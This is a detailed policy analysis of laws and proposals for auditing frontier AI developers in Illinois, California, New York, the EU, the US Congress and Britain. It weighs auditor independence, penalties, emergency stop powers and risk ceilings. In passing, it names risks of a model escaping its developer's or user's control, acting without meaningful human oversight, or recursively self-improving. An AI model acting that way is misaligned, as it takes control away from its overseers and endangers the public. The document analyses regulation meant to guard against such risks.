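The evidence supports using both public and private auditors, with a firm rule that developers should pay for their audits but should not choose who does them. Gujarat provides the strongest support for that rule, and the credit-rating agencies and Arthur Andersen show the harm of ignoring it. Brundage and colleagues are more cautious, and call for urgent research into other ways of paying auditors but do not yet recommend one. They also favour a mostly private system under public oversight, and several of them work for organisations that could win audit contracts.

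Stein and colleagues suggest a sensible way to divide the tasks. Public experts would do the most sensitive tests, such as those that need a model's weights or classified knowledge. Private firms under public oversight would run tests that only require sending requests to a model. They would also check security and governance, where other industries already have experienced auditors.

In Britain, AISI could run the sensitive tests while a separate statutory body licensed the private auditors, assigned them to developers and inspected their work. This separation would follow Kalkar and colleagues' rule that the licensing body should not carry out assessments itself, because it would then be judging its own work or that of its competitors.

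The statutory body would still need enough experts of its own to recognise a bad audit. Stein and colleagues estimate that public bodies in a jurisdiction as large as the United States or the European Union might need hundreds of staff for AI audits, as they do for nuclear safety. AISI has more than 100 technical staff.

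## What oversight of frontier developers is already in law?

Illinois is the first American state to require independent audits of frontier developers, starting in 2028. California will approve auditors but does not require developers to hire them, and New York is about to open an office that collects companies' reports. The European Commission has the strongest powers, because it can order a company to take a model off the EU market. None of these governments has assigned oversight of frontier developers to an independent statutory body.

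### Illinois and the yearly audit

The laws in California, New York and Illinois share what Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls a "core regulatory template". Large developers must publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, and they risk a penalty if they break their own rules. Illinois also requires an audit. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) found no equivalent in the other two states.

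The Illinois General Assembly passed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) by 52 votes to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July 2026.

The audit duty applies to a developer that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A developer that had raised billions from investors but sold very little would be exempt, however dangerous its model. The Act focuses on catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property. The model must contribute by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without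 meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

Each large developer must publish a framework that describes how it approaches ten subjects, including its risk thresholds, its safeguards, the security of its model weights and the dangers of using a model inside the company. The auditor reports whether the company has "substantially complied" with this part of the Act, which also requires the company to follow its own framework. The report must also explain any serious departures and assess the company's internal controls, including whether the managers responsible for safety have enough authority.

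The Act does not say how safe a model has to be, so a company could pass by following a weak framework. ARI, an American advocacy group, criticizes all three state laws in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* for not guaranteeing that a framework is adequate. The Act does forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a company would risk breaking the law by claiming that a weak framework was strong. But statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt.

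The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor needs experience of working with experts in frontier safety, but does not need a licence. These rules prevent the crudest kind of bribery, but they still let the developer choose and pay its own auditor, which is the arrangement that produced false readings in Gujarat. The Act does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a consultancy that earns money by installing a developer's models could audit that developer.

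Auditors get access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for their work, although the company can make them read documents on its premises and forbid them to take notes. The Act does not mention access to models. An auditor who wanted to test a model with its safeguards off would have to argue that it counts as material, which the company could dispute.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The developer decides what to redact to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, and must explain the redactions where it can. The agency and the attorney general may ask to see the report, but the Act allows redactions in that version too, so a company could keep an embarrassing passage from them by calling it a trade secret, and they would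 struggle to prove otherwise.

The Act's maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. An audit at Brundage and colleagues' second level could cost $1 million or more, so a company that skipped its first thorough audit might pay no more in penalties than it saved. Bad publicity would probably deter it more than the penalty. Only the Illinois attorney general can sue under the Act, so citizens and campaign groups cannot bring a case if the attorney general chooses not to. The attorney general is elected separately from the governor, which gives the office some independence, but nothing obliges the office to act.

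No official can stop a release on safety grounds. From January 2027, a large developer may not operate a frontier model in Illinois without filing a statement about its ownership and contacts and paying a fee, but the penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year. Large developers share the state's costs of administering the Act through these fees. A similar levy, which in Illinois pays mostly for paperwork, could protect a regulator's budget from a hostile legislature.

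The Illinois Act's duties to have a framework and an audit both begin on 1 January 2028. The Act sets no deadline for completing the first audit, so the first reports may not appear until 2029. The legislature Illinois elected in November 2026 will have nearly a year to change the audit duty before it starts.

### California's approved auditors

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on auditors on 9 September 2026. SB 813 concerns independent verification organizations (IVOs), and AB 1405 concerns everyone who sells AI audits.

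SB 813 gives the Government Operations Agency until January 2028 to decide how a private assessor can gain or lose IVO status. Under the final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency must consider an applicant's technical staff, methods and independence from the companies it assesses. An IVO may charge those companies market rates if the fee does not depend on its findings, but the law states that no developer has to hire one. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, called it a "voluntary flexible framework" in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

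A developer gets little legal benefit from volunteering for an audit. If someone sues over harm from its model, a court can consider the audit but does not have to treat it as proof that the developer was careful.

An early, more ambitious version of McNerney's bill would have let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). In a lawsuit over an injury, a court would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care. This scheme resembled Dean Ball's proposal.

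By June 2026 the bill instead created a California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for legislators, *SB 813* (2026), lists seven members with four-year terms. The governor would have appointed five of them, two from AI businesses and the others to represent academic research, civil society and workers. The attorney general and the head of the state's accountancy board would have held the other seats. The commission would have written minimum standards for AI systems and stricter ones for developers that wanted to exceed the minimum. Technology trade associations opposed the bill. The legislature then removed the commission from the bill and gave a reduced set of tasks to the Government Operations Agency, which sets criteria for assessors but no safety standard for models.

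The commission would have depended heavily on the governor, but its members would at least have had fixed terms, whereas the governor can dismiss the agency's secretary at any time. Even if one governor secured strict assessors, a later one could loosen the criteria without the legislature's approval.

AB 1405 is mandatory for auditors, not developers. From January 2029, anyone who sells or conducts audits of whether an AI company's controls meet state law must first join a public register run by the same agency. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) bars auditors from checking their own work, or auditing a company if they have a financial, business or employment tie to it that could reasonably be expected to affect their judgement. These restrictions are broader than the rule in Illinois. Auditors must also tell the company what they could not examine, but their report goes only to the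 company, and the law does not require anyone to publish it.

Registration is much weaker than a licence. Applicants describe their services and methods, but the agency does not have to assess their quality, though it can remove an auditor who breaks the rules. The legislature also relaxed one of those rules, which in an earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final law only bars them from seeking one during the audit.

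Auditors' fees are supposed to pay for the register. According to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) analysis, the agency estimated that an earlier version of the bill would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. If the final law cost the same and 50 firms registered, each would owe $100,000 to $200,000 a year, enough to deter a small non-profit.

California has built a system for supervising auditors before requiring any frontier developer to use them. The system could still be useful if a later law requires audits, because qualified assessors would already be available. It may not help with the audits in Illinois, though, since the register seems to cover only compliance with California's own laws.

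Other states are moving more cautiously. Kalkar and colleagues report that Connecticut has set up a pilot programme with up to five IVOs and that Virginia has asked a state commission to study whether they would work.

### New York's new office

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and signed substantial amendments to it in March 2026. AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* (2026) recounts that the amendments covered fewer developers, reduced the penalties and delayed enforcement until January 2027. They replaced the act's whole text and dropped its ban on releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That ban had been the state's only power to keep a model off the market. New York governors often sign a bill on condition that the legislature amends it afterwards, so this was probably a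 planned compromise.

In return, New York's law gained an office to oversee frontier developers from 1 January 2027. The office will sit within the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. According to PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828*, it will collect companies' filings, receive reports of serious incidents within 72 hours and publish a yearly anonymised report from 2028. It can also write rules, such as rules that make companies send it their safety frameworks or follow up after an incident. The BillTrack50 summary (2026) adds that large developers will pay the office's running costs, and that penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

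Unlike the AI testing institutes in London and Washington, the office is established by statute, but it is not independent because it belongs to a department whose head the governor appoints. Its job is also narrower than theirs, since it will read what companies send but has no duty to test models or inspect laboratories. The rules it can write seem to concern reporting, so it probably could not require audits without another act.

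### The European Union's AI Office

The EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) covers companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU, wherever they are based. Its strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Developers of these models must test them, protect them from theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

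Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) groups parts of the Illinois law with those of California and New York, because they generally rely on developers to assess and disclose their own risks. The EU does not require a yearly audit. Its voluntary code of practice, from July 2025, calls for developers to use independent outside evaluators for their riskiest models, with some exceptions. Meta refused to sign it.

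In the EU, by contrast, the European Commission can check a company's account. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. Articles 91 to 93 let it demand documents and evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary. It can then require the company to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. It can also fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with annual sales of $20 billion, the maximum would be $600 million, 200 times the largest penalty for one violation in Illinois. But these powers apply to models on the EU market, so they may not cover a model that a company uses only in its own laboratories.

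The Commission does this work through its AI Office, which it set up by its own decision in January 2024. The office is part of the Commission and, unlike the European Medicines Agency, has no legal identity or management board of its own. Its staff therefore work for a body that oversees AI developers and also wants Europe's AI industry to grow. Britain's old agriculture ministry had a similar conflict. The Commission is more independent than a national ministry in one respect, because its members may not take instructions from any government. A French president could lobby the AI Office to protect a French developer but could not give it orders.

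A scientific panel of up to 60 experts advises the office. Its members must be independent of AI developers, but the Commission selects them. If the panel suspects that a model poses a specific risk across the EU, it can send the Commission a formal warning called a *qualified alert*. The Commission may then investigate, but the Act does not oblige it to, a weakness the panel shares with Germany's climate council.

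### How the EU moved its own deadlines

The AI Act also regulates "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or decides who gets a loan. The main duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, and those for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, a year later. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, chiefly because the technical standards that companies would need were not ready. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reported that the amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline. The law moved the two dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

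The Commission, the European Parliament and the member states' governments agreed the original dates in 2024. The same three institutions later changed them, taking about eight months from proposal to law. EU law prevents one country from abandoning the rules alone, but it gives little protection when all three institutions want to change them.

There was a good case for waiting, since a company can hardly follow a standard that does not exist, but the institutions were partly responsible for the problem. The Commission had missed its February 2026 deadline for guidelines on which systems counted as high-risk. The delay also rewarded companies that had counted on a postponement and done nothing, like the builders on Kydland and Prescott's flood plain. Companies that had spent heavily to be ready by August 2026 gained no advantage over them.

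The powers over general-purpose models started on time, but an audit law that depends on a technical standard not yet written could still face the same delay. Its drafters could reduce that risk by naming a simpler fallback standard that applies if the full one is late.

### The laws side by side

The table shows what each system requires. California's column covers the two laws of September 2026. Congress could override any of the state laws.

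| | Illinois | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit duty | Yearly, from 2028 | None | None | None, but the Commission can evaluate a model |
| Auditor | Private firm that the developer chooses | Registered auditors and approved IVOs, if a developer wants one | None | AI Office, or experts the Commission appoints |
| Publication | Summary and redacted report | No duty to publish audits | Anonymised yearly report on the sector | No general duty to publish evaluations |
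| Power to stop a model | None on safety grounds | None | None | Can restrict, withdraw or recall it from the EU market |
| Funding | Developers pay for audits and the state's costs | Auditors' fees for the register | Charges on large developers | EU budget |
| Who can repeal | State legislature and governor | State legislature and governor | State legislature and governor | EU institutions |

Illinois law requires audits but provides no power to act on a dangerous finding. The European Commission has that power but is not required to audit. A law with both the requirement and the power would be much stronger than either, particularly if someone other than the developer chose the auditor.

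### Does anyone check the government?

These laws provide for checks on companies. None sets an AI safety target for government or appoints an independent body to report on whether officials are doing their jobs. The Illinois act's definition of a developer covers only non-governmental bodies, so a government laboratory training its own frontier model would not need an audit.

Each law gives officials some tasks. Starting in 2029, the Illinois agency must report every year on safety incidents and on how the legislature might improve the Act. New York's office has a similar duty. These reports could help legislators, but the officials who write them will also run the system, and they do not have to assess their own performance. Illinois officials must review companies' incident reports, but the Act does not require them to read the audit reports. California's agency has deadlines in 2028 and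 2029 but faces no penalty for missing them.

The EU comes closest to monitoring governments. Its member states had until August 2025 to name national authorities to enforce the AI Act, and they must report to the Commission every two years on whether those authorities have enough money and staff. The Commission can sue a government that breaks EU law, but many states still missed the deadline. The duties also cover only how states set up and resource enforcement. They don't require a government to meet a level of safety it has promised its citizens.

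The Commission faces a weaker check. By August 2028 it must evaluate whether the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, has sufficient powers and resources, and report to the Parliament and the member states. The Act does not assign a second evaluation to the scientific panel or any other outside body.

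## What bodies do the proposals in Washington and London describe?

The most detailed proposal in Washington, the FRONTIER Act, would put an official in the Commerce Department in charge of overseeing frontier developers. In London, a committee of MPs has recommended a regulator, separate from AISI, that could pause a model's training and block its release. The FRONTIER Act sets no safety target for government, and nobody in either capital appears to have proposed an AI body modelled on the Climate Change Act.

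### Three tiers of developer

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft on AI policy in June 2026. They then split it into separate bills so that each could go to the committee responsible for its subject (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). On 23 July, they introduced the bill on catastrophic risk, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It sorts developers into three tiers, and companies in higher tiers also have the duties of the tiers below.

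| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Also had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; undergo a yearly audit; register |
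| Very large frontier developer | Had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion over three years | Hire a licensed IVO, which reports at least every six months |

The spending test would cover some companies that the Illinois law does not. A developer that had spent $3 billion and sold $60 million of services over three years would need an audit under the federal bill but not in Illinois. If it had sold only $40 million, it would not need the federal audit however much it spent, but it would still have to report incidents.

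The definition of catastrophic risk is close to the one in Illinois. It leaves out lawful activity by the federal government.

### The audit and the assessment

The yearly compliance audit also follows the Illinois law, and the developer again chooses the auditor. The bill gives auditors access to staff and systems as well as documents, so they would have a stronger case for being allowed to test a model than in Illinois.

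The federal bill would give companies less freedom to write a weak framework. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days and review them every year. ARI had found the state laws too weak on this point. It responded to the federal bill with *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026).

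The bill's clauses on secrecy seem to conflict. One lets the developer redact the audit report that officials may ask to see, but another requires the developer to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of anything it publishes with redactions. AVERI is the research institute founded by Miles Brundage, the first author of *Frontier AI Auditing*. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, it called the bill the strongest federal proposal to date but wanted some of the auditing provisions clarified.

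For the largest developers, an IVO would also judge whether the framework and safeguards were adequate, including for models that a company uses only internally. Under the bill, safeguards are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of the probability and size of both.

Suppose a model would bring benefits worth $200 billion but could contribute to a disaster costing $10 trillion. If safeguards reduce the chance of that disaster to 1 per cent, the expected loss is $100 billion and the model passes the test. At 3 per cent, the expected loss is $300 billion and the model fails. Nobody can yet measure such chances precisely enough to tell 1 per cent from 3, so two honest assessors could reach opposite conclusions. The test also permits more risk as models become more useful. A model with benefits worth $1 trillion would pass with almost a 10 per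 cent chance of the same disaster. A fixed limit on risk would stay the same however large the benefits, but legislators would have to agree on the number.

Fathom (2026), a non-profit that developed and promotes the IVO model, sees an advantage in setting one public standard and letting competing assessors choose their methods. It also welcomes the government's power to revoke an assessor's licence, which gives assessors a reason to be strict. An IVO would lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had found the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer ignored.

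Licensing would have to be the main check on IVOs, because the bill protects them from lawsuits over a catastrophe. To overcome that protection, a victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that an IVO's deliberate misconduct caused death or serious injury. Developers would still choose and pay their own IVOs. The Under Secretary would have to write rules on conflicts of interest and could refuse a licence to an assessor too close to the industry, but the results from Gujarat suggest that assigning assessors to companies would be safer.

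### When an assessor finds a problem

The IVO would send its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. The developer would then have 14 days to describe what it had done, or planned to do, about the report's recommendations. A week later the IVO would give its opinion on whether those steps were enough. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer would have to send the government a summary that included this opinion, and publish a redacted version of the report.

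If new information overturned an earlier finding, the IVO would have seven days to send a supplemental report. The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment at any time, for instance after a serious incident. An audit can go out of date within days, and these rules deal with that problem fairly well.

They do much less to make a developer correct a fault. A company could probably meet its deadline by replying to a damning report that it planned no changes. The bill allows penalties of up to $1 million a day for refusing access, missing a report or misleading the government, but it does not list having inadequate safeguards as an offence. The Under Secretary's rules must cover "circumstances mandating corrective action", which might close the gap, but a later official could write those rules narrowly.

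The government would therefore have few options between publishing a bad report and stopping a model in an emergency. Fathom wants Congress to add powers to make companies fix weaknesses earlier. These could include a fine that grows until a company makes the recommended changes, or a ban on releasing new models until the IVO is satisfied. Without such powers, an IVO would influence a developer much as the Climate Change Committee influences ministers, by publishing criticism and waiting for a reply.

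### Emergency orders

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use because of an "imminent catastrophic risk". An IVO that found such a risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours, but the Secretary could decline to act.

An order would at first be provisional and last up to 45 days. Before issuing it, the Secretary would normally have to give the company a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too imminent to wait. The company could ask for a hearing within 10 days. The Secretary would then have 30 days to hold the hearing and decide, and would have to show that the evidence supported the order. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only by making a new finding. Courts could not review a provisional order on its own, except on constitutional grounds, but a company could challenge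 a final order in court.

The penalties for breaking an order are much larger than those in the rest of the bill. They could reach $10 million a day, and anyone who broke an order wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years. By default, an order would also cover later models trained largely on the suspended model's outputs. This power would extend to models that a company never releases, which the European Commission's powers may not cover.

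The bill is less clear about how early the Secretary could use this power. It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of a disaster. Under a literal reading, the risk has to exist now, but the disaster could be years away. Fathom evidently reads the clause more narrowly, since it complains that the government could act only once a catastrophe was imminent. A company facing an order would argue for the narrow reading, and a judge might have to choose between the two.

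The bill would also limit the government. Federal officials, including the president, could restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk only through the bill's emergency procedure, which would require them to give written reasons and inform Congress within three days. An administration that wanted to repeat the export controls it put on Mythos and Fable would have to follow this procedure if it relied on that ground, but could avoid it by relying on a different one.

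### Who would be in charge

The Commerce Secretary would appoint the Under Secretary without a Senate vote, and the bill sets no term of office. It also has no clause against dismissal, but this makes little difference because such a clause would probably not survive the Supreme Court's ruling in Trump v. Slaughter. The lack of Senate confirmation matters more, because confirmation is one of the few protections still available after that ruling. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary on emergency orders but does not need the Under Secretary's agreement.

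A hostile administration could postpone the assessments indefinitely without repealing anything, as Michael Howard could with the 1988 compensation scheme. The largest developers would not have to hire an IVO until a year after the Under Secretary licensed the first one with room for clients. The bill sets no deadline for that licence, so an Under Secretary could delay it by finding fault with every applicant.

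Even without deliberate delay, the scheme would start slowly. If the president signed the bill on 1 March 2027, the licensing rules would be due by late August. If the first licence followed on 1 December, the largest developers would have until December 2028 to hire an IVO, and the first regular report might arrive in June 2029, more than four months into the next presidency. The yearly compliance audits would start sooner, because developers would have to hire auditors within a year of the bill becoming law.

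A later Under Secretary could also exempt more developers by raising the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending. Under the bill, the thresholds would still have to cover developers that pose catastrophic risk, and any change would require public consultation and 180 days' notice. The Under Secretary could not lower the thresholds, so if better methods let companies train dangerous models with less computing power, Congress would have to pass another act to cover those companies.

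The bill provides almost no money for this work, and fees from large developers would cover only the cost of the register. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), the June draft would have given the existing testing centre, CAISI, a statutory basis and $300 million over three years. The July bill includes neither the money nor a role for the centre, so the Under Secretary's staff would depend on the money Congress gave them each year.

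### State laws and state attorneys general

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from requiring AI developers to make disclosures about catastrophic risk, undergo outside audits or report incidents. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois safety laws as targets. States could still protect children, regulate businesses that use AI and set rules for their own purchases.

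Industry groups argue for federal preemption of state AI laws because a company operating in fifty states needs one set of rules. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers of the Computer and Communications Industry Association made this argument and warned that inconsistent rules weigh most on smaller firms. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center replied that Congress should match the strongest state protections instead of removing them. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, objected that a three-year freeze on state laws was "a lifetime in AI". The freeze in the June draft would have expired after three years, but the one in the July bill has no end date.

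The ban on state rules has no separate start date, so it would presumably apply as soon as the bill became law, a year before developers would need a federal framework. AVERI wants the state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements are ready.

State audits could also help oversight outlast one administration. If a president stopped enforcing the federal rules, Illinois could continue its own audits, but the bill would prevent this. It partly makes up for the loss by letting state attorneys general, whom the president cannot dismiss, receive reports and sue developers for penalties. A developer could then face a suit from any of the fifty states.

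But the US attorney general could block or pause state lawsuits. If the federal government sued first, no state could bring a case over the same violations while that suit was under way. If a state sued first, a later federal suit would put the state's case on hold. The state's case would restart only if a court dismissed the federal one without a binding decision on its merits. An attorney general sympathetic to a developer could therefore stop a state's case by bringing a weak federal one and settling it.

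### The bill after the November elections

Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the bill, as LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows. By mid-November it had 11 co-sponsors from both parties, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported that OpenAI supports the independent audits but has not endorsed the bill as a whole. Its support does not extend to the emergency orders. The company, which would itself be subject to the audits, had never before backed a federal requirement for outside assessments.

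Obernolte told an industry conference in September that he hoped for a hearing in November and that a combined package might reach a vote in December. Then the Democrats won both houses of Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Her version would override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one. It would also require more incident reports and audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement. Trahan's 19 November summary also includes the change on state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

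The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January 2027, and its supporters would then have to reintroduce it. The new Senate will have 56 Democrats, so a united party would still need four Republicans to end debate. Donald Trump could also veto the bill. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules* notes that his administration has opposed binding safety mandates. If every member voted, overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Lau and colleagues give the Democrats at least 259 House seats, so a united party would need up to 31 Republican votes there and 11 in the Senate.

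Trahan's changes would probably make the law stronger but could make it harder to pass. Republicans who accepted federal audits in exchange for an end to state rules would lose much of what they had gained.

### Other plans in Washington

Several Democrats want to go further. Maria Cantwell, who is in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, has published a framework that calls for independent audits before a model's release and enforceable standards written by NIST. Audits before release would protect the public more than the FRONTIER Act, which would let a developer release a model between two assessments. But NIST is also part of the Commerce Department, so the standards would still be close to the same political pressures.

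The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would pause advanced AI development until Congress had set up a federal agency to protect the public. Developers normally gain when a regulator is late or short of staff, but under this bill they could not resume advanced development until the agency existed. They would therefore have a strong reason to want it set up quickly, and also a reason to accept a very weak one. The president could dismiss the agency's head at will. Abdul El-Sayed, a newly elected senator, also proposes an independent safety agency.

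Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act is narrower. It would require companies to keep the technical ability to shut down their systems and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents. A shutdown might contain the damage, but the bill provides no check before an incident.

Representative Josh Gottheimer, another Democrat, has proposed government review of AI models. A separate bill of his, the Stop Rogue AI Act, would have NIST write security standards for organisations that use AI agents, according to Crowell & Moring. Standards for users would add little to the oversight of developers.

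Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published principles for audits in an essay in November 2026. Zoë Baird, a former Commerce Department official, has called for a temporary congressional commission. A commission that only investigated and advised would be legally safer than a new regulator. It could help design a lasting institution but, being temporary, could not itself watch over later governments.

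### A separate regulator for Britain

The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a cross-party group of MPs, published *Guardrails for growth: AI safety and security* on 18 November 2026. The committee listed ten gaps and recommended a regulator, separate from AISI, with powers to pause training and block deployment. By convention the government replies within about two months, but it doesn't have to accept any of the recommendations.

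Companies show AISI their unreleased models voluntarily, and they might show it less if the same officials could stop a release. Separating the two bodies would reduce this risk but not remove it, since companies would expect AISI to warn the regulator about a dangerous model. Parliament would have to decide whether AISI must pass on its findings. Without that requirement, the regulator would have to build its own expertise or hire outside auditors.

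Britain could block a model's release in its own market, as the European Commission can in the EU. A pause in training would be harder to enforce, because much of the training of the largest models takes place in American data centres. A British order would have most force against a company with staff and property in Britain, such as Google DeepMind, which is based in London.

Two months earlier, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, which includes both MPs and peers, had called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. A regulator for all of AI would deal with hiring software and facial recognition as well as frontier models. It might be harder to abolish, because more people would depend on it. But its staff would have to split their time between catastrophic risk and complaints about existing harms, and those complaints would usually be easier to prove.

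ControlAI, a campaign group, wants a regulator that licenses developers. Britain's nuclear regulator already works this way. Under the FRONTIER Act, an office without money or staff would produce no assessments and developers would carry on. If a government neglected a licensing regulator in the same way, developers would be left waiting for permission, so they would press ministers to fund it properly and to make licences easy to get. A mistaken refusal would also do more harm under licensing, because the regulator could hold back a useful model without having to show that it was dangerous.

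The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank founded by the former prime minister, has argued that AISI should be independent but should not become a regulator. This fits the MPs' plan for AISI, though it would not by itself give anyone power over developers. Such a statute could protect AISI's budget and its right to publish, but companies' cooperation with access would remain voluntary unless the statute also required it.

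The most detailed British text is the Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill, which Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, first introduced in 2023. It would require the technology secretary to create an AI Authority by regulations. The Authority would look for gaps between existing regulators, accredit independent auditors and monitor how well the whole regulatory system works. Businesses that develop or use AI would have to let the accredited auditors examine their systems. This requirement covers a huge number of companies. Most of them pose no catastrophic risk, and an authority with a small budget could easily spend it all on them.

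Ministers would create the Authority through regulations, so its founding rules would also be easier to change than an act. The bill leaves important questions to those regulations, such as how ministers would appoint the Authority's members. In a Lords debate on 4 June 2026, one speaker was still pressing for other measures from the bill, including a responsible AI officer in each business and labels on AI products (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The speaker quoted the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, which had called the government's approach "chronically insufficient".

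The proposals differ most in who could stop a model and when.

| Proposal | Body | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Office in the Commerce Department | Commerce Secretary, if the risk is imminent |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Department of Homeland Security | Its secretary, after certain catastrophic incidents |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | New federal agency | A pause on advanced development until the agency exists |
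| Commons committee | Regulator separate from AISI | The regulator could pause training or block release |
| ControlAI | Licensing regulator | The regulator could refuse a licence |
| Lord Holmes's bill | AI Authority | Not among its listed functions |
| Tony Blair Institute | Independent AISI | None |

### Reports on the government

The part of the FRONTIER Act closest to government monitoring is a yearly report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), whose head the president cannot dismiss. The GAO would tell two congressional committees how many IVOs had licences, whether they could meet demand and how independent they were from the AI industry. The first report would be due a year after the bill became law, when there might be hardly any IVOs.

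Other reports would come from the officials who ran the system. Starting in 2028, the Under Secretary would send Congress and the president a yearly summary of incidents, and the Commerce Secretary would report twice a year on emergency orders. These reports would help Congress follow events, but neither official would have much reason to draw attention to a warning the department had ignored.

Lord Holmes's Authority would have a broader monitoring role, since it would judge the whole regulatory system. But it would have no statutory target to judge ministers against, and ministers would create it through regulations.

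The GAO's report would at least probably get a response, because existing law requires the head of a federal agency to tell Congress within 180 days what the agency has done about a GAO recommendation. Congress could build on this by asking the GAO to report each year on whether the Commerce Department had issued its rules on time, licensed enough IVOs and acted on their warnings. This would need no new body, and the GAO could measure the department's progress against the deadlines in the bill.

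## Could AI safety have fixed targets and budgets, as carbon emissions do?

Parliament could set a legal limit on the risk from AI, but nobody could tell from experience whether developers were keeping to it. A target for audits would be much easier to check, and voters could fairly blame ministers for missing it.

### What makes a carbon budget workable

Carbon budgets have four advantages. All emissions share one unit, the tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent, so officials can add a car's emissions to a power station's. Governments have agreed on how to compile inventories of them. The economy changes slowly enough for a cap set twelve years ahead to make sense, and scientists know roughly how much warming each tonne causes.

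Some researchers already describe AI risk in terms of budgets. *CENTRY* (2026) sets a maximum risk for each of an AI system's datasets, hardware and models, and adds the three to get the system's total. Adding risks requires expressing them in the same unit, but the risks from frontier AI include deaths from a biological weapon, money lost to hackers and damage to public trust. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, found little research on whether the usual methods of adding up risks work for AI. They also write that it is unclear whether one unacceptable risk should make a whole model unacceptable.

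### A ceiling on catastrophic risk

Regulators in other industries limit how likely a harm may be. In American aviation, failures that would stop a plane from flying on and landing safely should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. In Britain's nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

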